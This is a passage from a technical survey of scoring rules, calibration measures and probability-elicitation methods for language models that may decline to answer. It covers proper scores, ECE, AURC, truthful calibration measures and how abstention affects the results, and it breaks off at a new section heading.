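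This is the strongest reply to the impossibility results, but it works only for respondents who treat their uncertainty this way. A respondent who averages her range into a single belief of 60% loses about 0.0033 points, on average, by reporting "50% to 70%" instead of "60%" (own calculation), because the random draws usually land away from 60%. Ben would therefore report a range only if he had no single probability for heads. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

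### Probabilities about probabilities

Machine learning researchers have tried to capture ignorance with *second-order distributions*, which give a probability to each possible set of probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler imagine a factory that makes only two kinds of trick coin, one that lands heads a quarter of the time and one that lands heads three quarters of the time. If Ben thinks his coin is equally likely to be either kind, his overall probability of heads is 50%. Ana's is also 50%, but she is sure that her coin is fair. Their second-order distributions differ, and the difference describes what Ben doesn't know.

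Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any score gives a model an incentive to report such a distribution honestly. The respondent calculates the expected score by averaging over the possible probabilities and then over the outcomes. With one observed outcome, only the average probability of each outcome affects the result. Ana and Ben again face the same expected scores, so no strictly proper score exists.

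Bengs and colleagues' theorem for questions with a finite number of possible outcomes covers two classes of scores: those that are nearly continuous and always improve as the average probability of the true outcome rises, and some that can improve as it falls. They acknowledge that these classes don't include every possible score, and conclude only that there "seems" to be no suitable one.

The theorem, as stated in their January 2023 preprint, rules out even scores that are merely proper, which is too strong a claim for the first class. With two possible outcomes, the Brier score applied to the average probability meets the conditions of that class, and no report beats the honest one. It isn't strictly proper, because it depends only on the average of the second-order distribution (own derivation). The theorem is still right to rule out strictly proper scores, and Ana and Ben's identical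 expected scores prove this without any conditions on the formula.

Bengs and colleagues say the failure occurs because the scorer compares a claim about probabilities with an outcome, when only observed probabilities could test the claim. For coins, the scorer can get around this by flipping the same coin twice. Ana expects the results to match 50% of the time. Ben expects them to match 62.5% of the time, because a biased coin is more likely to land the same way twice (own calculation). An ordinary proper score for the pair of results can therefore distinguish Ana from Ben. Looking up the same trivia answer twice adds no information, so this remedy works only when ignorance has some further consequence that the scorer can observe.

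### Separating the answers from the decision to decline

No outcome can confirm that a respondent feels ignorant, so a scorer can stop asking for a probability on "I don't know". The respondent instead gives a distribution over the real answers to every question and separately chooses whether to answer or decline. The scorer applies a strictly proper score to the distribution and a threshold score to the choice. If the two scores are added, the respondent can maximise each separately, so she reports her true belief and declines when her confidence is below the threshold (own derivation).

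For this to work, the proper score must also cover the questions she declines. Suppose the threshold score gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, and the scorer adds the single-confidence Brier score only when the respondent answers. A respondent with confidence p then expects

p − (1 − p) − p(1 − p) = p² + p − 1

from answering. This is positive only if p is above about 0.62, although the threshold was meant to be 0.5 (own calculation). Declining has become a way to avoid the Brier penalty. Ravikumar's proposal avoids this problem by reporting the two scores side by side instead of adding them.

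Research on classifiers that can abstain uses the same separation. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) describes systems that receive a fixed penalty for abstaining. As with a threshold score, this penalty determines how confident a system should be before it answers. Some of these systems train a *rejector*, a second function that decides when to abstain. Others add a rejection label to the possible answers and abstain when it has the highest score. This label resembles "I don't know" in DCS, but the system uses the label's score only to decide whether to abstain, so the score doesn't have to be an honest probability.

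A separate rejector also has an advantage when the classifier's confidence is unreliable, because it can learn to decline a type of question on which the classifier is often confidently wrong. As Mao recounts, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in 2016 that abstaining below a fixed confidence is generally not the best policy unless the classifier is already the best possible one.

### Naming several answers

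A respondent who can rule out Mars but can't choose between the other three planets has partial knowledge that a refusal wouldn't show. In 2012, Marco Zaffalon, Giorgio Corani and Denis Mauá proposed a score for classifiers that may return several answers instead of one. It starts from *discounted accuracy*, which gives 1/n points for a set of n answers that includes the right one, and nothing for a set that doesn't.

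Under discounted accuracy alone, a set of answers never has a higher expected score than the likeliest single answer. The expected score for naming two answers is half their combined probability, which can't exceed the probability of the likelier one. Zaffalon and his colleagues noted that naming both answers is less risky than picking one at random, because it guarantees half a point whenever one of them is right. They therefore added a reward for caution, which in one version raises the score for a pair that includes the right answer from 0.5 to 0.65 points. A quadratic curve through this value gives about 0.47 points for a set of three and 0.36 for a set of four.

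The table shows the expected score of the best set of each size for three different beliefs (own calculation):

| Answers named | Belief 26/25/25/24 | Belief 40/31/27/2 | Belief 70/10/10/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest one | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Likeliest two | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Likeliest three | 0.35 | 0.457 | 0.42 |
| All four | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The respondent who is almost guessing should name all four planets, which amounts to saying "I don't know". One who gives the four answers probabilities of 40%, 31%, 27% and 2% should name the top two, and one who puts 70% on a single answer should name only that answer.

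The scorer can check each of these responses by seeing whether the named set includes the right answer. However, the best set depends only on the respondent's belief and the size of the reward for caution. If the scorer raised the reward for a pair to 0.80, as another version does, the respondent with the 40/31/27/2 belief would name three answers instead of two without knowing any less (own calculation). Ana and Ben would still both name heads and tails. The set shows which answers the respondent considers worth keeping, but not how well founded her probabilities are.

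### Spreading the abstention mass evenly

A scorer who wants to keep "I don't know" inside the distribution has to say how probability placed there counts towards the answers. One rule is to divide it equally among them and then apply the Brier score (own construction). If a report gives answer i the probability rᵢ and "I don't know" the probability a, the scorer replaces rᵢ with

rᵢ + a/k

where k is the number of answers. In the error-hedging report from Burns's pair, "I don't know" has 1%, so each of the four answers gains a quarter of a percentage point. In the abstention-hedging report it has 39%, so each gains 9.75 points:

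| Report | C (right) after spreading | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging toward abstention | 49.75% | −0.347 |
| Hedging toward errors | 40.25% | −0.529 |
| Full abstention | 25% | −0.750 |

(Own calculation.)

Hedging toward abstention now scores better than hedging toward error, as Burns intended. Full abstention ranks last of the three reports, whereas DCS ranks it between the other two. The error-hedging report beats full abstention because it puts 40% on the right answer, more than the 25% of a blind guess. Spreading also avoids the main fault of rescaling, which gives a perfect score to a report with 1% on the right answer and 99% on "I don't know". With spreading, that report scores −0.735, slightly better than full abstention (own calculation).

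The rule is proper. Its expected score is a constant minus the squared distance between the respondent's belief and the spread-out report, so she maximizes it by putting her actual beliefs on the answers and nothing on "I don't know". But other reports can do equally well. If her belief in every answer is at least a/k, she can subtract a/k from each and put the total, a, on "I don't know". The scorer adds the same amounts back, so her score is unchanged whichever answer is true. She can therefore put anything from zero to k times her smallest belief on "I don't know".

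For the respondent with the 26/25/25/24 belief, this range runs from 0% to 96%. She can report those probabilities directly, or put 2/1/1/0 on the answers and 96% on "I don't know". The respondent with the 97/1/1/1 belief can put at most 4% there. A scorer could remove the ambiguity by asking everyone to put as much as possible on "I don't know", but that amount would depend only on the probability a respondent gives her least likely answer. If she rules out Mars and considers the other three planets equally likely, she would have to put 0% on "I don't know", although she has no idea which of the three is right.

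The scorer also has to announce the rule in advance. Someone who writes 15/5/40/1 with 39% on "I don't know" may mean that, if forced to choose, she would keep the same proportions and be about 66% sure of C. Under even spreading, her report counts as 49.75% on C, which lowers her expected score by 0.038 compared with reporting her beliefs directly (own calculation).

### When abstaining ties with a uniform report

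Under even spreading, full abstention becomes a uniform report, which gives every answer the same probability. With k possible answers, both score 1/k − 1 whichever answer is true, or −0.75 with four answers. A respondent whose belief is exactly uniform can choose either. Anyone else expects a higher score from reporting her belief, but the gain can be tiny. For the 26/25/25/24 belief, it is 0.0002 points (own calculation).

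A scorer who breaks the tie by scoring abstention at −0.74 instead of −0.75 discourages honest reports near the uniform one. A respondent who gives one of the four answers 33% and divides the rest evenly now expects a better score from abstaining, so the scorer never learns which answer the respondent preferred. An honest report becomes worthwhile only when the favourite has at least about 34%. If abstention scores less than −0.75, it is worse than an honest report for every belief (own calculation).

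The same thing happens with other scores, and the geometry shows why. A fixed score for abstaining is a horizontal line. If it rises above the curve of honest expected scores anywhere, some respondents will prefer abstaining to answering honestly, so it can at most touch the curve at its lowest point. That point is the uniform belief for the Brier score and zero confidence in the chosen answer for BAS, which is why BAS gives 0 to both an abstention and a stated confidence of zero.

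The tie is useful in some tests. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) shows stock charts to models that can read images and asks whether the price will rise. In one part of the test, each chart counts once with "up" as the correct answer and once with "down", so it contains no information about the outcome. The best stated probability under any strictly proper score is then 50%, and Wang scores an abstention as if the model had said 50%. A model can therefore abstain or say 50% without losing points, and loses points only if it states a different probability. The stated probabilities of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, were on average 22 percentage points away from 50%, which by Wang's bound added at least 0.05 points of squared error per chart.

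## Measuring calibration when some questions are declined

In the stock-chart test, the right confidence was 50% for every question. On ordinary questions, a scorer can check calibration only over many answers, and the result depends on how she groups them and on which questions the model declined.

### Expected calibration error

The most common measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE, which Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, trace to a 1997 paper by Foster and Vohra. The scorer sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, for example ten bins of equal width. She then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

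ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Bin b holds n_b of the N answers, conf_b is their average confidence, and acc_b is the share that were right. A lower ECE is better, and 0 means that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It states 90% confidence in 100 of its answers and gets 90 of them right. It states 60% confidence in the other 100 and gets 30 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0 in the first bin and 0.30 in the second, and each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15.

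The choice of bins can greatly affect ECE. Suppose another model gives 100 answers at 62% confidence, of which 78 are right, and 100 answers at 78%, of which 62 are right. With ten bins, the groups fall into different bins and ECE is 0.16. With five bins, both fall between 60% and 80%, the errors cancel, and ECE is 0 (own calculation). Very narrow bins can inflate ECE. If a bin holds a single answer at 70% confidence, its gap is 0.30 or 0.70 even if 70% was the correct probability. Ravikumar therefore asks leaderboard operators to state which binning method they use, or to show that their results hold under several.

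### Why a low ECE is not enough

Like Brier's forecaster who said 30% every day, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its ECE is 0, but its confidence tells the user nothing about which answers to trust. The Brier score detects this, and a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows how. For a single stated confidence, the average Brier score splits into three parts:

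Brier score = resolution − reliability − uncertainty

- *Reliability* is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, Σ_b (n_b/N)(conf_b − acc_b)². Despite its name, it is an error, and a calibrated model has a reliability of 0.
- *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy ā, Σ_b (n_b/N)(acc_b − ā)². It is high when the stated confidence separates answers that are usually right from answers that are usually wrong.
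- *Uncertainty* is ā(1 − ā), which depends only on the overall accuracy.

The split is exact when all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence.

Another measure, the *area under the risk–coverage curve* (AURC), uses confidence only to rank the answers. The scorer sorts them from most to least confident, then works out the error rate for the first answer, the first two, and so on up to the full set. AURC is the average of these error rates, so lower is better. If five answers in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and AURC is 0.20. It would be 0.13 if both errors came last (own calculation).

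AURC also depends on accuracy. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, AURC is close to the overall error rate. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the small model Phi-4 got 91.5% of SimpleQA questions wrong and had an AURC of 0.91, so ranking its answers by confidence was hardly better than ordering them at random.

The table compares four models that each answer 200 questions and get 120 right, so uncertainty is 0.24 for all of them (own calculation, with tied answers in random order for AURC):

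| Model | Stated confidence (share right) | ECE | AURC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 200 (60%) | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | −0.240 |
| B | 90% on 100 (90%), 30% on 100 (30%) | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.090 | −0.150 |
| C | 90% on 100 (90%), 60% on 100 (30%) | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.045 | 0.090 | −0.195 |
| D | 99% on 100 (90%), 95% on 100 (30%) | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.215 | 0.090 | −0.365 |

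ECE is the same for Model A and Model B. Yet a reader who only wants answers with at least a 75% chance of being right can use 100 of Model B's answers, 90 of which are right, and none of Model A's. ECE even ranks Model A above Model C, although Model C's confidence shows which half of its answers is more accurate.

AURC has the opposite weakness. It gives Models B, C and D the same value because they rank their answers by confidence in the same order, even though Model D assigns 95% confidence to answers that are usually wrong. The Brier score depends on both confidence levels and their ranking, and it ranks the models B, C, A, D. BAS gives the same order, with scores of 0.36, 0.31, 0.23 and −0.31.

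### How declining changes the result

Suppose Model C declines the 100 questions on which it is 60% sure. Only the 100 answers at 90% confidence remain, and 90 of them are right, so ECE falls from 0.15 to 0. But the model's beliefs haven't changed. If it had to answer the declined questions, it would still assign 60% confidence to its answers and be right only 30% of the time.

A proper score has the same problem if the scorer applies it only to answered questions. Model C's average Brier score rises from −0.195 to −0.090, which is better than the score of Model B, which answered every question and was perfectly calibrated. BAS is less affected if the scorer counts every question and gives each refusal a zero. Model C's average then rises only from 0.314 to 0.335. This rise reflects the harm its overconfident answers would have done to readers (own calculation).

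Declining can also make a well-calibrated model look worse. Suppose Model A still assigns 60% confidence to every answer but declines 50 questions, of which it would have got only 10 right. It now gets 110 of 150 right, or 73%, and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.13 (own calculation). The refusals were sensible, but they relied on information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

Ravikumar warns that a model that answers only when confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone. He considers calibration figures strictly comparable only between models with the same coverage, the share of questions they answer. Models rarely have the same coverage. In the SimpleQA results he rescored, they left between 0.9% and 75.3% of questions unattempted.

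Treating each refusal as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 works for BAS but not for ECE. Such an answer counts as perfectly calibrated, so including refusals lowers the average calibration error. For example, a model that gives 20 answers at 95% confidence, gets half of them wrong and declines 180 other questions has an ECE of 0.45 on its answers, but 0.045 with the refusals included (own calculation).

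A better solution, described earlier, is to have the model state its confidence on every question, including those it declines. Model C's ECE then stays at 0.15 no matter which questions it declines. Ravikumar also recommends that new benchmarks collect a confidence for each question.

If that isn't possible, researchers can report coverage beside the calibration figures. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this when comparing the confidence a model states with an estimate read from its internal activations. Some responses contain no usable confidence score, which affects the measurement in the same way as a refusal. On one set of questions, Qwen3-14B gave a usable score in only 72.3% of its responses, with an ECE of 0.436. The internal estimate covered every response and had an ECE of 0.078.

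Readers can use the reported coverage to check how much the missing responses could matter. Even if those responses had all been perfectly calibrated, the ECE of the stated confidence would have been about 0.32, four times that of the internal estimate (own calculation).

### Raw and conditional probabilities

When a report includes "I don't know", the scorer must also choose which number to treat as the confidence. In Burns's abstention-hedging report, the *raw* probability p of the right answer is 0.40. Its *conditional* probability, given that the model commits to an answer, is p/m, where m is the committed mass. Here m is 0.61, so the conditional probability is about 0.66.

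Suppose a model gives reports with these proportions on 100 questions. If its top answer is right on 40 of them, the raw probabilities are perfectly calibrated and the conditional ones have an ECE of 0.26. If it is right on 66, the conditional probabilities are almost perfectly calibrated and the raw ones have an ECE of 0.26 (own calculation). A published ECE therefore means little unless the researchers say which probability they used.

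Checking calibration with the raw probability tests whether a reader can take that number as the chance that the answer is right. The raw probability can match this chance for the top answer, but not for all the options at once. If each question has exactly one right option, the options' chances of being right add up to 100%, but the raw probabilities in this report add up to only 61%. Any report that puts some probability on "I don't know" therefore understates the options' combined chance of being right (own derivation).

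The conditional probability p/m measures how reliable the answers are when the model gives one. It suits a chatbot that draws its response at random from the report and so declines 39% of the time. It doesn't test the abstention mass, because a model could double or halve m without changing p/m. Like the rescaling discussed earlier, it can also turn a report that is almost entirely "I don't know" into a claim of certainty. Weighting each report by m reduces this problem, because such a report then gets very little weight.

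Ravikumar uses both the raw success rate and the success rate among answers given. Suppose a model is asked the same question ten times and gives four right answers, two wrong ones and four refusals. Its raw success rate is 40%, but it is right in four of the six cases where it answers, or 67%. The scorer compares the 67% with a threshold of 0.5 to decide whether answering is worthwhile, because that depends on how often the model is right when it answers. She uses the raw rates to calculate the model's actual score, which covers all ten responses, including the refusals.

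### Reporting three numbers together

Ravikumar's September 2026 proposal uses a threshold score, an abstention rate and a proper score on answered questions, but only the threshold score ranks the models. On that score, a model beats one that declines every question exactly when its accuracy on the questions it attempts is higher than the threshold. The abstention rate is how often a model declined, and the proper score measures whether its confidence is good enough for deciding when to decline. A model that never answers has no proper score, so it can't win on that measure.

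This is a large improvement on accuracy alone, but the three numbers can still hide a serious fault. Suppose Models B and C face a threshold of 0.75, with a penalty of three points for a wrong answer. Both answer the 100 questions on which they are 90% sure and decline the rest. They get the same three numbers:

- threshold score: (90 − 3 × 10)/200 = 0.30
- abstention rate: 50%
- Brier score on answered questions: −0.09

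On the questions they declined, Model B's 30% confidence was accurate, while Model C's 60% was much too high. If someone uses the models at a new threshold of 0.5, Model B still declines the hard questions and scores 0.40, but Model C answers them, gets 70 wrong and scores 0.20 (own calculation). Rescoring the original answers at the new threshold wouldn't reveal this difference, because Model C's refusals would stay in the data. The scorer would have to run the test again with the new threshold in the prompt, or ask for confidence on the declined questions.

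The three numbers also don't show where the probability outside the chosen answer goes.

Averages can also hide which users receive the refusals. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that declines medical questions in Swahili because it can't answer them well. The model is right to decline, but users should know that it does. It would be unfair if the model declined more often in Swahili on questions it could answer as well in Swahili as in another language. He therefore recommends reporting each group's abstention rate alongside accuracy on attempted questions, with questions matched for difficulty.

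### Calibration measures that reward dishonesty

Another fault of ECE is that a model can lower it by misstating its beliefs. The simplest way is to give its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, as Model A does.

*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster whose events have evenly spaced probabilities from almost 0 to 1. With 1,000 events and a separate group for every stated probability, an honest forecaster has an expected ECE of about 0.33, because each group contains a single outcome. A forecaster who always says 50% has an expected ECE of about 0.01. With ten bins, the figures are 0.03 and 0.01, so the honest forecaster still scores worse (own calculation). Hartline and colleagues proved that this problem affected all the calibration measures known at the time. Replacing every forecast with the average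 of all the forecasts never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) began the systematic study of this problem. It defines a calibration measure as *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimises her expected error, at least approximately, by reporting them. This resembles properness, but a proper score grades each forecast separately, while a calibration measure grades a whole set together. Hartline and colleagues note that the forecaster's own beliefs can replace the true probabilities in this definition.

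A measure that always gives 0 is truthful but useless, so a calibration measure should also be *complete* and *sound*. It is complete if a calibrated forecaster's error shrinks to 0 as the number of forecasts grows, and sound if a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not. The Brier score is truthful but not complete. For example, Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its score would stay near −0.15 however many questions it answered.

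#### When forecasters see the outcomes as they go

Haghtalab and colleagues studied forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. In their main example, days come in blocks of three. On the first day a coin flip decides whether it rains, on the second it never rains, and on the third it always does. An honest forecaster gives the chance of rain as 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the number of rainy first days usually differs from 50 by a few, so her ECE averages about 0.013.

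A dishonest forecaster can get a calibration error of exactly 0. If it rains on the first day, she says 50% again on the second, when she knows it will stay dry. If the first day is dry, she says 50% again on the third, when she knows it will rain. In every block, she then forecasts 50% on one wet day and one dry day. The Brier score penalises this by lowering her average from −0.083 to −0.167 (own calculation).

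All the calibration measures that Haghtalab and colleagues examined had large gaps of this kind, apart from proper scores, which are not complete. They proposed a new measure that calculates an existing calibration error on only a random subset of the days. The forecaster can no longer balance her errors exactly because she doesn't know which days will count. They proved that an honest forecaster's expected error is then at most a fixed multiple of the lowest possible one.

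Later work showed why they had to settle for approximate truthfulness. According to Hartline and colleagues, *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) ruled out exact truthfulness in this setting for measures that also limit how much people can lose by acting on the forecasts, compared with always taking the best single action. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful when forecasters see past outcomes before making each new forecast, even if the outcomes are independent.

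The proof relies on an unlikely outcome. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether it rains on each of the first n days, and rain is certain on each of the next n. Occasionally the first n days are all dry, which makes an honest forecaster's 50% forecasts look badly calibrated. If she keeps saying 50% on the next n days, even though rain is certain, it will have rained on half of the days and she will look perfectly calibrated. When n is large, a complete and sound measure has to give a better score to this record than to the honest one. This version of the argument assumes that the order of the days doesn't affect the measure, but Gokul and colleagues extend it to measures that depend on the order.

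The theorem has little practical importance, because this run of bad luck has only a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of happening. Gokul and colleagues construct complete and sound measures for which the possible advantage from lying shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. They take an existing calibration error, subtract an allowance for chance variation and add a small amount of squared error.

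#### When all the answers come first

Most tests of language models are simpler, because the model gives all its answers before it learns any results. Hartline and colleagues proved that an exactly truthful, complete and sound measure exists in this case. Their measure adds up the differences between stated probability and outcome in each bin, squares each total, adds the squares and divides by N². Unlike the usual squared version of ECE, it doesn't divide each bin's total by the bin's size.

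If rᵢ is the stated probability and pᵢ the true one, the expected error is

(1/N²) Σ_b (Σ_{i in b} (rᵢ − pᵢ))² + (1/N²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The second term comes from chance and doesn't depend on the forecasts or the bins. The first term can't be negative and is 0 for an honest forecaster, so honesty is optimal for any way of forming the bins that doesn't depend on the outcomes. The paper's main measure uses two bins, with the boundary at a random point between 0 and 1, and averages the error over all possible boundaries.

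The proof requires independent outcomes so that the variances in each bin add up. Test questions may not be independent. If several depend on the same fact, a model that has learned that fact incorrectly will get them all wrong.

The measure also does little to detect a model that gives less informative probabilities than it could. If 200 questions are drawn at random from a large pool, Model B's expected error is 0.00075 and Model A's is 0.0012, but chance variation in a single test is larger than this difference (own calculation). The Brier score is much better at separating an informative model from an uninformative one.

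Lu and colleagues show that on questions with several options, a truthful yes-or-no measure stops being truthful when the scorer applies it to the confidence in the top answer, because the model also chooses which answer that is. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 25%, 25% and 0%. Over n such questions, honest reports have an expected error of 0.25/n. If the model instead reports 25% for every option and the tie-breaking rule selects one that really has a 25% chance, the expected error falls to 0.1875/n. The model scores better with a worse answer because whether a 25% answer is right is more predictable than whether a 50% answer is right.

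Their correction adds the share of wrong answers, divided by n. An honestly reported answer with probability p of being right then contributes 1 − p² to the expected error, apart from a constant factor. This contribution is smallest for the most likely answer. The reward used by Damani and colleagues is equivalent, since its expected value is p² for an honest report.

Lu and colleagues tested several measures on image classifiers at different stages of training. With 2,000 bins, less accurate versions of one classifier tended to have a higher ECE (the rank correlation between error rate and ECE was 0.97). With five bins the correlation was −0.28, so the more accurate versions looked slightly worse calibrated. A truthful measure that uses the probability of every class was much more stable, with correlations of 0.99 with 2,000 bins and 0.88 with five. The corrected measure for the top answer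 fell from 0.998 to 0.27, so truthfulness didn't remove the dependence on bins. Lu and colleagues add that their guarantees about rankings may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, because these models can be far from calibrated.

None of these measures accounts for refusals. They remove the incentive to misstate confidence on a fixed set of questions, but a model that can choose which questions to answer can still improve its result by declining some. Under the two-bin measure, Model C's error falls from 0.0225 to 0 when it declines the half of the questions on which it is overconfident (own calculation).

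### What each measure detects

Wu and colleagues compare accuracy, ECE, AURC, the Brier score, the log score and BAS. They report models with nearly equal ECE and AURC but very different BAS. The table below adds DCS and covers refusals and leftover probability, which their comparison leaves out. It assumes that ECE, AURC and BAS use the confidence in the chosen answer, while the Brier and log scores use a probability for every option.

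| Measure | Level of confidence | Ranking of answers by confidence | Abstention | Where leftover probability goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No | No | Counts as an error | No |
| ECE | Yes, but errors within a bin can cancel | No | Usually leaves out declined questions, so declining can change the result | No |
| AURC | No | Yes, mixed with accuracy | Drops the least confident answers itself, and needs a confidence for each refusal | No |
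| Brier score | Yes | Yes | Needs an extra rule | Partly: how concentrated it is on particular wrong answers |
| Log score | Yes | Yes | Needs an extra rule | No |
| BAS | Yes, with a heavier penalty for overconfidence | Yes | Scores 0, the same as zero confidence | No |
| DCS | Yes, but can reward exaggeration | Yes | Full abstention scores 0, and partial abstention shrinks the score | Partly: separates wrong answers from "I don't know", but not one wrong answer from another |

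## Getting the probabilities out of a model, and what the scores have found

All these measures need a reported probability distribution over answers, which a language model doesn't automatically provide. Researchers can extract one in several ways, which can give different probabilities for the same model and question. A published score therefore depends on the extraction method as well as the model.

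### Likelihoods of listed options

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can use these probabilities without letting the model write anything:

1. Give the model the question followed by one of the options.
2. Multiply the probabilities of the option's tokens, each calculated from the text before it. The product is the option's *likelihood*.
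3. Do the same for every other option, including "I don't know".
4. Divide each likelihood by the total, so that the results add up to 1.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranks options this way for models with published weights. Closed models' token probabilities aren't accessible, so it has those models write out an answer instead.

Long options are at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1. A common remedy is *length normalisation*, which replaces the product with the average probability per token (the geometric mean). This can reverse the ranking. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.10, and "I don't know" has four tokens with a probability of 0.50 each. The raw likelihoods are 0.10 and 0.0625, which gives "I don't know" 38% of the total. Length normalisation raises its share to 83% (own calculation).

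Length normalisation also makes the reported distribution flatter. If two four-token answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 per token, the first gets 99% of the total under raw likelihoods but only 75% under length normalisation (own calculation), and that 75% isn't the chance that the model would write that answer.

The same option can also correspond to several tokens, for example with and without a leading space. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds the variants' probabilities together. An option with two variants at 0.25 each then ranks above an option with a single variant at 0.40, although a model that always writes its most likely token would write the second. The paper also records the total probability of the listed options before rescaling. A low total means that the model put most of its probability on other tokens, which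 the rescaled probabilities don't show.

The wording of the answer options also affects their probabilities. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) paraphrased the options in existing tests and kept the most likely version of each. For a small model on one set of science questions, this raised the average log-likelihood of right answers by 1.50 and of wrong answers by 1.79. Accuracy changed little because the two increases were similar.

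Such a shift does not cancel out if only the wording of "I don't know" changes. A rise of 1.50 makes an option about 4.5 times as likely relative to the others. If a model had given 20% to each of four answers and to "I don't know", the probability of "I don't know" would rise to 53%, and the researcher's choice of phrase alone would improve DCS from −0.32 to −0.11 (own calculation).

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), scoring an option's full text instead of only its letter changed accuracy by two to three percentage points.

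### Repeated sampling

Another method is to randomly sample many of the model's answers to the same question and count them. The researcher groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "Michael Jackson" and "M. Jackson", and uses each group's share as its probability. Refusals form their own group, so the method measures how often the model declines. It needs no specially worded option for declining, and it also works with closed models.

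Repeated sampling takes extra compute and gives noisy estimates. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) found that 30% to 50% of samples were duplicates when answers were short. Duplicates show how probable an answer is, but a handful of samples gives only a rough estimate. With ten samples, the estimate for an answer that the model gives half the time has a standard error of 16 percentage points (own calculation).

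The noise is especially harmful under BAS. Suppose a model gives the same answer to a question 90% of the time, and that answer is right on 90% of such questions. Reporting 90% confidence would give an average score of 0.67. If the researcher instead estimates the confidence from ten samples, all ten agree on about a third of the questions, and the estimate for those questions is 100%. The average score then falls to 0.45, even with confidence capped at 0.9999 (own calculation).

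Fadeeva and colleagues instead use *beam search*, which looks for the most likely distinct answers and records the probability of each. In their illustration, two of five random samples name Michael Jackson, for a confidence of 40%. Beam search gives 58% after adding up two spellings of his name. They prove that a beam estimate from ten candidates is more accurate than an estimate from ten random samples whenever the candidates' probabilities add up to more than 84%. About 23% of the trivia questions they checked met this condition, but beam search can also be more accurate when it isn't met. Beam search needs the token probabilities, so it can't be used with most closed models.

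Grouping can also introduce errors. If the grouping method treats "1969" and "July 1969" as different answers, it splits the model's confidence between them. If it merges answers that differ in an important detail, it makes the model look more confident than it is.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer, as a number between 0 and 1. This needs only one response and works with any model, but the model writes the number as text, so it may not match the probabilities the model used to generate the answer.

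Stated confidence is usually too high. In tests by Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B answered 6.6% of the questions in a corrected version of SimpleQA correctly, and its ECE was 0.66. Xi and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Kumaran that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If so, stated confidence reflects how likely the model is to submit an answer, and threshold scores that use it as the probability of being right will be misleading for many answers.

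A researcher can also ask a model for several candidate answers with a probability for each, which is called *top-k* elicitation. Considering alternatives tends to reduce overconfidence. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked for every plausible answer, with probabilities that add up to 1. On open-ended questions, they added "None of the above" to cover answers the model hadn't listed.

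On the same open-ended questions, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.28 with a single confidence, 0.19 with two candidates and 0.10 with a full distribution, and its accuracy was about the same in all three formats. The benefit didn't extend to mathematics, where a model that has worked through a calculation rarely has a second plausible answer. On olympiad problems, the full distribution lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 73% to 67% and raised its ECE from 0.24 to 0.31.

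Including "None of the above" stops the format from forcing the model to be too confident. Without it, a model that lists three answers with probabilities adding up to 1 must give one of them at least 33%, even if it thinks all three are probably wrong. When Wang and colleagues removed "None of the above", ECE on open-ended questions rose from 0.33 to 0.50 for the small Qwen model and from 0.10 to 0.13 for GPT-4.1.

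Without the instruction that the probabilities must add up to 1, GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.14 to 0.22. Rescaling those probabilities afterwards so that they added up to 1 lowered the ECE to 0.11, slightly better than with the instruction. On open-ended questions, however, the rescaled probabilities were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The probabilities a model states can differ from its token probabilities, even over the same options. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) asked models how groups of people would answer survey questions. The models' token probabilities were concentrated on too few options. Their stated percentages were closer to the groups' actual spread of opinion, but didn't always match the models' own choices. Either set of numbers could serve as the report *r*, so "the model's distribution" is ambiguous unless the researcher says how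 it was obtained.

### Asking whether an answer is true

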